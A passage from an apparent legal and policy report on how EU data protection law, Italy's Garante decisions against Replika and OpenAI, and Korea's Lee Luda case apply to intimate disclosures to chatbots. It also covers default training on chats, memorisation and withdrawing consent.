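1. The company must have a lawful interest of its own, or be serving someone else's.
2. It must need the data for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. The interests and rights of the person concerned must not outweigh the company's, taking into account what she could reasonably expect.

The first step is easy to pass. In 2024 the Court accepted that a commercial interest could qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The second step was harder for the association, because it could have asked its members first. A chatbot company could ask its users even more easily, because they are already talking to its chatbot.

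Applied to the ordinary personal data in Ruth's conversation, the tests come out roughly as follows.

| Use | Contract | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| Replying | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Remembering, after she turned memory on | Probably | Possible |
| Remembering by default | Arguable for a companion, doubtful for a general assistant | Possible, if she would expect it and can object |
| Keeping full transcripts for years | Unlikely | Weak |
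| Training | No | Possible, but disputed |

Memory is the difficult case. A companion app that forgets its user between conversations is arguably not the product she signed up for, so its maker can plausibly call memory indispensable. ChatGPT works without memory, and the option to turn memory off is good evidence of that. But memory may count as indispensable when a user deliberately turns it on, because she has then asked for it as a service in its own right. Neither argument justifies keeping every word when a one-line note would be enough.

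The legal basis for training is easier to identify. In guidelines from 2019, the EDPB said that a contract is generally not an appropriate basis for improving a service, since the company could deliver the service without the improvement. That usually leaves legitimate interest, which the EDPB accepted as a possible basis in its December 2024 opinion on AI models. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to carry out its three-step test. The Garante noted that Luka's impact assessment cited legitimate interest for developing the model but gave no arguments on the three steps.

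Passing all three steps does not lift the ban on using health data. A company would still need Ruth's explicit consent before training a model on her account of her miscarriage, unless it had first altered the text so that nobody could connect it with her.

### Taking consent back

If Ruth withdraws her consent, the company must stop using her data on that basis, but its earlier use remains lawful. Under Article 17, it must also erase the data without undue delay unless it has another legal basis for keeping them or an exception applies, such as needing them for a legal claim. The company normally has a month to tell her what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complicated requests.

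Ruth's rights depend on the legal basis the company chose. If it relies on legitimate interest, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If it relies on a contract, she has no consent to withdraw and no general right to object, though she can close her account and argue that the company no longer needs the data. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that asked for consent can't switch to legitimate interest when the consent turns out to be invalid. The choice of basis matters less for the miscarriage, because the company also needs an exception under Article 9 to use health data, and here that exception is Ruth's explicit consent. Once she withdraws it, the company must stop using her health data, even if a contract covers the rest of the chat.

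Products such as ChatGPT keep saved memories after a user deletes the chat, which fits awkwardly with these rules. A company relying on explicit consent could argue that deleting a chat doesn't withdraw that consent, since the user may only be tidying up. But if a user can consent with one tick and must search through several separate records to undo it, withdrawing is plainly not as easy as consenting.

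### Children

Article 8 sets an age for consent to online services offered directly to children. The age is 16, but member states can lower it to as little as 13. Italy has chosen 14 and France 15. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did.

This rule is uncomfortable when applied to confidences. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had turned to a chatbot when distressed had told nobody, and some presumably had reasons for not telling a parent. The GDPR's preamble says that parental consent shouldn't be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. That was surely meant for helplines and school counsellors, and the provider of a companion app would have to show that the app deserved the same treatment.

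Article 8 also has a gap, because it applies only when a company relies on consent and offers its service directly to children. The Garante dropped its charge under this article because Luka did not offer Replika to minors, so it had no duty to find a legal basis for using their data. Other articles still required the company to keep children out. But a service can avoid the rule on children's consent by declaring itself adults-only, even if children use it.

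### The Digital Omnibus and what regulators have said

Regulators seem to have paid more attention to how companion apps behave than to what they retain. In February 2025, the Dutch data protection authority reported on nine popular apps for friendship or mental health and warned that their answers could be unreliable and even harmful, including for people in a crisis. The EDPB's consent guidelines predate persistent memory in language-model chatbots, so applying them to saved memories requires analogy, as above.

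In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Legislators are still considering the part that would amend the GDPR. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to another part, which postpones obligations under the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An early draft of the European Commission's proposal to simplify EU privacy rules would have narrowed the definition of special category data. The final proposal kept the existing definition, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, so the Court's rulings on inferred data stand. The Commission did propose to confirm legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI, and to add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in that context.

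The member states have changed their minds about the first of these. In April 2026 they opposed it, although the EU's data protection authorities were willing to accept it with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that includes it as a new Article 88bis. Under this article, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People could object whatever legal basis the company used, which would give Ruth a right she lacks today if her app relies on a contract.

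The exception for sensitive data is narrower. It covers such data only if they end up in training material without the company having set out to collect them. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia had objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

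The campaign group noyb is much more critical. In *AI*, a statement issued two days after the vote, it calls the plan "digital expropriation" and says the plan would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That seems overstated if the balancing step survives, as Cornelißen reads the text. But noyb has a point about how the test would work in practice, because once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, the first step is a formality and a company will find it easier to argue that the third step, balancing, favours it. noyb also counts Germany among the plan's supporters, whereas Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole.

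Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does. Rudl gives February 2027 as the expected date, which now looks optimistic. In December 2026 the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within the EPP, its largest group (*Digital Omnibus*).

Even if the Council's text became law, it would do little for a company that wanted to keep a record of Ruth's miscarriage. The software wrote the note about her health by design, so the note isn't something left in training data by accident. The maker of a companion app would also struggle to call intimate disclosures incidental when it designed and advertised the app as a place to make them. The maker of a general assistant would have a better case, at least for training, since most people don't open it to talk about their health.

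## What did Italy's orders against Replika decide?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for three failures in how it was running the app in early 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, its privacy policy gave them too little information, and it had no means of keeping children out. The Garante did not decide whether telling a companion app a secret counts as consent. Luka is challenging the decision in court, and a Rome judge's annulment of a larger fine against OpenAI may help its case.

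### The emergency block of February 2023

The case started with media reports of tests in which Replika gave replies that were wholly unsuitable for children. The Garante then found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people even when they said they were underage.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president, using a power reserved for urgent cases, temporarily limited Luka's use of personal data from anyone in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), covered adults as well, partly because Luka could not tell which users were children. Luka complied by blocking the app and the website in Italy. Adults there presumably lost access to companions they had confided in for months.

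The order comes closer to addressing confiding in distress than anything later in the case. It notes that Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and manage stress, and finds that features that affect a person's mood could increase the risks to vulnerable people. The 2025 decision repeats this description of the advertising but makes no separate finding about adults in distress.

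In the order, the Garante said it could hardly identify Luka's legal basis for processing personal data because the privacy policy disclosed so little. It ruled out contract as the basis for processing children's data, because minors in Italy can't validly make a contract for a service that takes so much of their personal data. It listed Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25 of the GDPR as infringed, but didn't explain why it included Article 9 or name any special category data that Luka had used.

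### The conditions for reopening

Luka asked the Garante twice to lift the block and attended a hearing in May. In June it offered to end sexual conversations in Italy. It would run a free version and a paid one with "romantic" content, using the payment card as an extra age check.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to:

1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
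2. put an age check on every registration page;
3. stop a child who had been refused from immediately trying again with a different date of birth;
4. give users in Italy an easy way to object to the use of their data and to see, correct or erase them;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language;
6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

Only the first and fourth conditions directly concern what happens to an adult's disclosures. None of the six required Luka to get consent for using health data or to keep conversations for a shorter time. Luka reported in July that it had met all six and would apply the measures when the service reopened in Italy.

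### What Luka said it did with conversations

Luka described its practices most fully in a letter of 8 May 2023, which the Garante's 2025 decision summarises. Luka said it used conversations for two purposes, "Chatbot Interaction" and "Model Development".

"Chatbot Interaction" meant running the app. Luka kept a database that could include a user's basic profile, topics of conversation, questions, and preferences or interests. The model generated each reply from the most recent part of the conversation. Luka's legal basis for this processing was its contract with the user.

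Model Development meant improving the language model behind the app. Luka collected users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", and their ratings of whole conversations as "happy", "neutral" or "sad". It also took "snippets", small parts of conversations that gave these ratings context. It said it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then shuffled the snippets at random. Staff or software then labelled the results, used them to look for patterns and develop filters, and tested the model. Luka relied on legitimate interest for this purpose.

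Luka also told the Garante that it did not use personal data for Model Development, because the snippets no longer identified anyone. This seems inconsistent with its reliance on legitimate interest, since a company needs a legal basis only for using personal data. On the most charitable reading, the legal basis covered the earlier step of taking real conversations and removing names from them. That step used Ruth's words while they were still linked to her, even if removing names made the resulting snippet anonymous, which it may not have.

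Luka said it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing, limited its own staff's access to them, and shared them only with essential service providers bound to confidentiality. It also said it stored personal data in encrypted databases on Amazon's servers in the United States. The Garante reported these statements without confirming them.

The letter also described filters that looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter found one, the chatbot might change the subject or offer self-help resources. That is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with Luka's claim five weeks earlier that it collected no special category data, because a company that builds such filters knows that its users talk about self-harm.

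Luka said it kept data for "as long as it deems reasonably necessary" to give users a safe, enjoyable and successful experience, and chat data long enough to retrieve information for a "seamless conversation experience". It also kept user data to make the de-identified snippets, and the Garante noted there that Luka had specified nothing further. Luka gave no specific period for any of these. Old conversations are always of some use to a companion that draws on them, so under the "reasonably necessary" test Luka could have kept an account like Ruth's of her miscarriage for as long as she had the app.

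### The three infringements

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. Luka did not submit a defence or ask for a hearing, and the Garante ruled on 10 April 2025. It judged Luka's conduct as of 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order, and noted what had changed since.

| Infringement | On 2 February 2023 | In April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified for each use (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6) | Policy listed possible grounds in general terms and omitted model development | Corrected in a new policy |
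| Inadequate privacy information (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13) | English only, incomplete and in places misleading | Improved, but three faults remained |
| No age checks (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)) | None at registration or during use | Checks in place, but easy to get round |

In the privacy policy in force in February 2023, Luka said that it used data when this was necessary for the service, the user had consented, or data protection law otherwise authorised it. It didn't specify which ground applied to which use. Users couldn't tell whether Luka relied on consent or contract to store their conversations, or what basis it had for developing the model. Luka later produced an impact assessment that separated these two purposes and gave a basis for each. But the document was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen those bases before the block.

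The Garante ruled that Luka had failed to identify its legal bases, not that it had none. Luka remedied the infringement by listing the bases in a new privacy policy dated 23 February 2024, four days before the charges. Rewriting the policy would not have given Luka a right to use people's conversations if it had lacked one.

The second infringement concerned the information in the policy. The policy was in English and did not distinguish chatting from model development, specify how long Luka kept data, or state that the service was for adults only. It also gave users the false impression that Luka made automated decisions about them with legal or similarly serious effects.

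The policy also stated that users consented to the transfer of their information to the United States. Luka told the Garante that no transfer took place in the legal sense, because it collected the data directly from users instead of sending it on from Europe. The Garante accepted this explanation and concluded that the policy was misleading.

On age checks, the Garante relied on data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's stated purpose was to serve adults, so any data it collected from children was more than it needed. The Garante considered this especially serious because the conversations were highly sensitive and foreign media had reported cases of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

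### What was still wrong in 2025

By April 2025 Replika asked for a date of birth and made users who failed the check wait 24 hours. The Garante's technical tests found that a child could avoid the wait by browsing in private mode and entering another email address, even an invented one. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile section and keep using the app. Replika checked a user's age during conversation only if the user unambiguously claimed to be under 18, and then merely asked them to confirm they were an adult. Users could now flag inappropriate conversations, but the Garante couldn't determine what happened when they did.

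The privacy policy was still only in English and could still mislead people about data transfers to the United States. It still gave neither storage periods nor the criteria for setting them, almost two years after Luka had told the Garante that it kept data for as long as it thought necessary.

That omission is the fault most relevant to persistent memory. Someone deciding whether to tell a companion about a miscarriage might reasonably want to know whether the record will be kept for a month or ten years. The Garante gave Luka thirty days to correct the policy and the age checks, and sixty to report what it had done.

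The order required Luka only to state its storage periods or the criteria for setting them, not to shorten them. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR separately prohibits keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The Garante quoted that rule but did not charge Luka with breaking it. Luka could therefore comply with this decision by announcing a very long storage period.

### What the Garante left undecided

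The Garante did not mention Article 9 in its charges or findings, so it never ruled on Luka's argument that spontaneous sharing is explicit consent.

The passage about the United States in Luka's 2022 policy began, "By using our services or providing us with any information, you consent". The policy thus treated telling the app something as consent, at least to moving and storing the information. The Garante quoted the passage and criticised it for misleading people about transfers, but did not consider whether anyone can consent in this way.

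The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent on the grounds that Replika was not offered to minors. That reasoning looks doubtful because, according to the Garante's own emergency order, Replika's terms of service let teenagers under 18 use the app with permission from a parent or guardian, and banned only children under 13. In its 2025 decision, the Garante dismissed the privacy policy's wording about under-13s as an error and did not discuss the terms' clause on parental permission.

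The Garante did not decide whether contract or legitimate interest could justify what Luka did, and expressly reserved that question for a separate investigation. This is probably the most important gap in the decision, because every company that runs a companion app needs to know the answer. The decision therefore does not establish that Replika used people's confidences without any valid legal basis.

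The Garante announced the second investigation on 19 May 2025, together with the fine. According to its press release, it asked Luka about the whole life cycle of the model behind Replika, including what kinds of personal data Luka used, how it assessed risks, how it protected data during training, and whether it anonymised or pseudonymised any data. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers in a way the company can reverse.

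The Garante's *Press Room*, a list of its main English announcements up to 27 July 2026, includes no outcome for the investigation. This is weak evidence that it is still open, because the list is selective and also omits the €5 million fine.

Luka's court challenge is also unresolved, according to a note on the published decision. While it is pending, the Garante may not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order that imposed the fine, and the published decision omits the passages about the fine. The press release still gives the amount, and an EDPB notice links the fine to all three sets of infringements.

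### Why a Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine

The Garante's case against ChatGPT followed much the same course. The regulator imposed an emergency ban in March 2023, suspended the ban on conditions in April, and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Several of the infringements were also similar. The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training its models, had given people inadequate privacy information, and had no system for checking ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

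On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the others, so the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI committed the infringements.

The argument depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company has an establishment in the EU and its use of data affects people in several member states, the national authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment normally takes the lead. If the company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act in its own territory.

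OpenAI moved from the second situation to the first during the case. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment under the GDPR. The Garante still issued its decision that November.

The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before the Irish authority took over. It had sent Ireland the files on continuing infringements and kept the rest. The judge rejected this division, relying mainly on an EDPB opinion from 2019. Under that opinion, the power to act can shift until there is a final decision, so if a company acquires a main or only establishment in the EU during proceedings, the authority handling them must transfer the case to the new lead authority.

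The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, but the judge replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". The Garante's approach would also require a court to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before deciding whether the authority could investigate it, and it could leave two authorities handling parts of the same case. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

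*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), a commentary written before the court published its reasons, calls the OpenAI fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe concerning the launch period of generative AI. That overlooks Luka's fine, which concerns Replika in February 2023. The commentary is more persuasive about the effect of the emergency ban on OpenAI, which introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks. Luka also added age checks soon after its own block, two years before its fine. In both cases, the threat of losing Italian users seems to have changed the product faster than the fine did.

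### Could the same argument help Luka?

The Rome judgment could help Luka considerably if Luka can prove that it had an establishment in the Netherlands. In May 2023, it told the Garante that it had employees there, including some who helped decide how it used personal data and ran its language model worldwide. If they amounted to its only EU establishment, the Dutch authority should have led the case.

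The Garante found no evidence that Luka had an establishment in the Netherlands. Luka had not given the name or address of a Dutch company, or supplied any registration documents. Its privacy policy never mentioned the Netherlands, and its terms of service described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante therefore treated Luka as having no EU establishment and acted under the rule for foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. As proof that Luka offered Replika in Italy, the Garante used Luka's statement that it had blocked Italian users.

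OpenAI's position was much stronger than Luka's because it had a named Irish subsidiary and formal recognition from the Irish authority almost nine months before the Garante's decision. Luka has described only some staff. That may still be enough, because an establishment doesn't have to be a separate company. The Rome judgment cites an earlier Italian ruling that a stable organisation carrying on real activity, "even minimal", was enough to bring a foreign company under the Garante's authority. But Luka would have to show a court who these employees were, what they did and when they did it.

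Under the Rome court's reasoning, Luka could succeed by proving that the Dutch establishment existed before the final decision of 10 April 2025 and still existed on that date, even if it had not existed in February 2023. The Garante could not defend the decision by pointing out that it had assessed all three infringements as of February 2023, because the judge rejected essentially that distinction.

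Another judge might disagree with the Rome judgment, which a single judge issued at first instance. Cross-Border Data Forum reported the day after the ruling that the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal. Luka's argument looks weak on the evidence it gave the Garante. It would become strong only if Luka produced documents in court that it had failed to produce during the investigation.

If Luka won on this ground, the Garante would lose its fine, but the court would not need to consider whether Luka had a valid legal basis for processing users' confidences. The Dutch authority might then have to begin again.

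### The later fine against Character.AI

The Garante had another chance to consider intimate disclosures when it investigated Character.AI. On 3 July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the company behind the app, €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's fine. Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reported shortcomings in the company's privacy information, age checks and safeguards for minors. The company had also been late to assess the risks to people's data and to appoint a representative in the EU.

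Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) does not list Article 6 on legal bases, Article 7 on the conditions for consent or Article 9 on sensitive data among the articles infringed. It does list Article 14, which requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. That finding could in principle cover a partner like Tom, whom a user has described to a chatbot, but it could equally refer to data the company gathered elsewhere to train its models.

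## Can users consent to having intimate conversations train a model?

People can consent to this, but the largest chatbot companies don't ask in a way that would get their consent. They train on consumers' conversations unless the user turns a setting off, and someone who has never touched the setting may not know it exists. Allowing training also has more lasting effects than turning memory on, because a company can delete a note about Ruth's miscarriage but can't easily remove her conversation's influence from a model it has already trained.

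### From a conversation to a change in the model

Suppose the company behind Ruth's companion wants to train on what she wrote that night. Its software first selects conversations from users who haven't opted out. It may favour conversations that users have rated, since a rating shows which replies worked. Filters then look for names, phone numbers and other identifiers to delete or mask. Staff or contractors may read some conversations and label them, for instance by marking which of two replies to a grieving person is better.

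The last step is to adjust the model, which consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. These determine how probable the model considers each possible next word. In the simplest kind of training, the software measures how badly the model predicted the text:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *x*ₜ for the word at position *t*. The total, *L*, is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words in the text. The software then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L*. If the model gave "quiet" a 1% chance of following "Tom goes", that chance might be 1.1% afterwards.

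A company can also use Ruth's message only as a prompt, and adjust the model towards the reply that the reviewers preferred. This trains the model to answer messages like hers rather than to write them. Or it can train a separate program to recognise messages from people in danger. These methods carry different risks, but users seldom learn which one a company uses.

Memory affects only Ruth's own conversations, but training changes weights that serve every user. Each adjustment starts from weights that earlier conversations have changed, so the model has no separate part that holds Ruth's contribution.

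### What the companies do by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself. Businesses generally get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in.

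The table gives the position for four of the companies. Anthropic's entry is based on its own notices up to July 2026, and the others come from King and colleagues.

| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A setting | Some or all indefinitely; temporary chats for 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes | A setting | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
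| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years for chats that staff have reviewed |
| Meta | Yes | None clearly given | As long as Meta considers necessary |

It is unclear whether Google lets users opt out, because King and colleagues say in their summary that it does but write elsewhere that it offers no obvious way to do so. They also found that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, so the shorter retention periods have exceptions. These policies change often, but in October 2026 ChatGPT still had a separate setting for training.

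Google warns users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations", and OpenAI gives similar advice, because people at both companies may read chats. The advice is sensible for someone drafting a letter but of little use to someone who opened the app because they had nobody else to confide in.

Four of the six developers also appear to train on teenagers' chats. Google does so only if the teenager opts in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and don't describe treating their chats differently, so King and colleagues infer that these companies train on them too.

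The study does not cover companion apps. Replika's maker, as it told the Garante, trained on snippets of conversation without relying on users' consent.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users could now choose whether to allow training. New users would choose at signup. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after 8 October they would have to choose to keep using Claude.

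Anthropic presented this as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company may use the data unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair. Users had to respond to the question, which is better than a default hidden in a menu, but those who accepted the terms without changing the setting had allowed training.

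The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats. If Ruth had told Claude about her miscarriage before the change and reopened that chat later, her earlier messages would presumably have become eligible for training too. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. It uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", but doesn't say in the announcement what counts as sensitive.

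Users still controlled the training setting in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. But ConductAtlas, summarising the January 2026 policy, reports that even if users turn the setting off, Anthropic may still train on conversations that it has flagged for safety review or that users have submitted as feedback. Conversations about suicide are among the most likely to be flagged, so opting out might not cover some of the most intimate disclosures.

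### Is a pre-set switch consent?

Under the GDPR, continuing to use an app does not count as consent. The law's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent, and continued use doesn't show agreement any more than scrolling down a page does.

But a company in Europe may not need to treat the switch as consent. King and colleagues found that every developer that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interest as its basis for collecting data. The switch is then a way for users to object. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before any training starts, among the measures that can reduce the effect on users and so help a company pass the balancing test. It also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting conversations and training on them. A delay of a few weeks would let Ruth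 reconsider when she was less upset.

Even with an opt-out, the company would normally need explicit consent for health data. The Board excluded special category data from the opinion, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out.

Defaults pose an ethical problem because they reveal so little about what users want. King and colleagues note that most people never change them. Someone who leaves training on may approve of it, not care, or never have heard of it, and the company can't tell which. If consent means intentionally authorising something, only those who approve have consented.

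OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make users feel guilty for refusing. That seems a little harsh, because training on one person's chats can help others. The bigger fault is that OpenAI mentions only the benefit in the label. A user deciding whether to allow training on intimate conversations would also want to know that reviewers might read them and that turning the switch off later won't undo past training.

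### The case of Lee Luda

A South Korean case tested a much vaguer form of permission. The start-up Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to get relationship advice. It used those messages to build Lee Luda, also known as Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users within a month, but by early January 2021 users were complaining about its racist and homophobic remarks, which led the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to investigate.

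The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports the regulator's finding that Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database that supplied Lee Luda's replies. A stranger chatting with Lee Luda could therefore receive a sentence that a real woman had written to her boyfriend.

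Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented. Its Science of Love app displayed the words "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy", according to The Asia Business Daily, and civic groups objected that Korean law required separate consent for each item. The terms also mentioned "New Service Development". The regulator held that this clause was not explicit consent, because users could not have expected from it that their messages would be used to build and run a chatbot. It found that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

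Another problem, which The Korea Times (2021) identified, was that Scatter Lab had never asked the other people in the conversations for permission. Even a fully informed user of Science of Love could not have given permission for a partner's half of the messages, just as Ruth can't give it for Tom.

On 28 April 2021 the regulator found eight violations and imposed a total of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. This was a 55.5 million won fine plus a 47.8 million won penalty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The total equals about 15 US cents for each person whose messages went into the training data.

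On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of users in a civil suit against Scatter Lab, as Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports. It found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It also rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research, which Korean law exempts from the need for consent. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won ($73 to about $290) per person, and Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. If all 600,000 users could claim the lowest amount, the total would be 60 billion won, or roughly 580 times the regulator's penalty.

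Korean rules have since become easier for companies to satisfy. 방 (2026) explains in *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* that under the regulator's 2026 guidance, a company may be able to improve its own chatbot with users' chats without separate consent. The training must be reasonably related to the original purpose, users must be able to foresee it, and it must not unfairly harm their interests. Clear notice and an opt-out help meet those conditions. From 9 March 2027, a new exemption will let companies use lawfully collected data for AI development beyond the original purpose if the regulator approves and anonymous or pseudonymised data wouldn't be enough.

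Scatter Lab would still struggle under the 2026 guidance, since few people who asked an app whether their boyfriend liked them could have foreseen that their messages would train the chatbot Lee Luda. But the case is a weaker precedent against a company that trains a companion on users' conversations with it and tells them so.

### When a model repeats its training data

Memorisation is when a model repeats text from its training data. It happens when training has made each word of a passage so probable that the model will produce the rest if given the beginning. Suppose Ruth wrote a 20-word sentence. If the model gives each correct next word a 50% chance, it will reproduce the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. At 95% per word, it will do so about 36% of the time.

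A model is unlikely to memorize a passage that appears once in a vast amount of text, but repetition makes memorization much more likely. This is a reason to take extra care with confidences, because grieving people tend to tell the same story many times. Software that removes exact duplicates from training data could miss 40 slightly different accounts of the same miscarriage.

King and colleagues note that models have disclosed personal data both by accident and under deliberate attack, and that attackers have repeatedly bypassed companies' safeguards. Anthropic describes one safeguard in its policies, which is to train the model not to repeat personal data even when someone asks for it. This training makes disclosure less likely but doesn't remove the data.

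Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights over their data don't apply to the model itself (IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* recounts the dispute). That December the EDPB said it would treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data about the people in the training data, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, intentionally or not. The EDPB's approach seems better because one model may be able to repeat someone's secret when another can't, so each needs testing.

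### Why removing names may not be enough

Ruth's story could identify her even if it contains no names. Suppose 20 women in her city had a miscarriage that week, one in five of them was depressed in her twenties, and one in ten teaches primary school. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of women who fit all three is 20 × 1/5 × 1/10, or 0.4. A reader who knows that Ruth fits can be fairly confident that the story is hers. Most strangers couldn't make the connection, but her sister or a colleague could, and they may be the people she least wants to read it.

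Some companies remove little identifying information from the data they release. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The messages included 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. The regulator ruled that the release broke the law on pseudonymised data.

More careful removal also has limits. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, a model could still guess almost half of users' personal attributes after software had anonymised their messages. Guessing traits is easier than identifying a person, but a few correct traits often make that possible. King and colleagues cite a real case in which reporters interviewed contractors who read chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the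 material.

Of the six developers, only Microsoft stated in its policies that it removes identifying details from chats before training. Others may do so without mentioning it. But the details that make an intimate disclosure useful for training, such as what happened, in what order and how the person felt, are often the ones a friend would recognise.

### What withdrawal can achieve

If Ruth changes her mind before training starts, the company can leave her conversation out. Once training has started, turning off the setting protects what she writes next, and deleting the old conversation should keep it out of later training, but neither changes the models that already exist.

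The reliable way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her conversation. That is extremely expensive to do for one person, but companies replace their models often, and the next one might be trained without it. Replacing the model removes her influence only if the company doesn't build the new model on top of the old one or train it on the old one's answers.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computation. Typically, a developer adjusts the finished model so that it becomes less likely to produce particular text, while trying to preserve its other abilities. It is difficult to verify that this has worked, because a model that no longer completes Ruth's sentence might still reveal the facts when someone words the question differently. Finding what to remove is also a problem, since King and colleagues consider it practically impossible to isolate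 the effect of any one piece of training data. A filter that blocks certain answers is simpler, but it leaves the model unchanged.

*Opinion 28/2024* describes these methods as useful but does not require any of them in every case. For example, the EDPB suggests that companies let people report when a model has repeated their data, so the companies can reproduce the problem and try unlearning techniques.

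Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so whether the company must also change the model depends on whether it still contains Ruth's personal data. If it does, running the model may involve using those data, which would require a legal justification. If the model is anonymous, she has no claim over it, even though her conversation helped to make it.

### Models trained unlawfully

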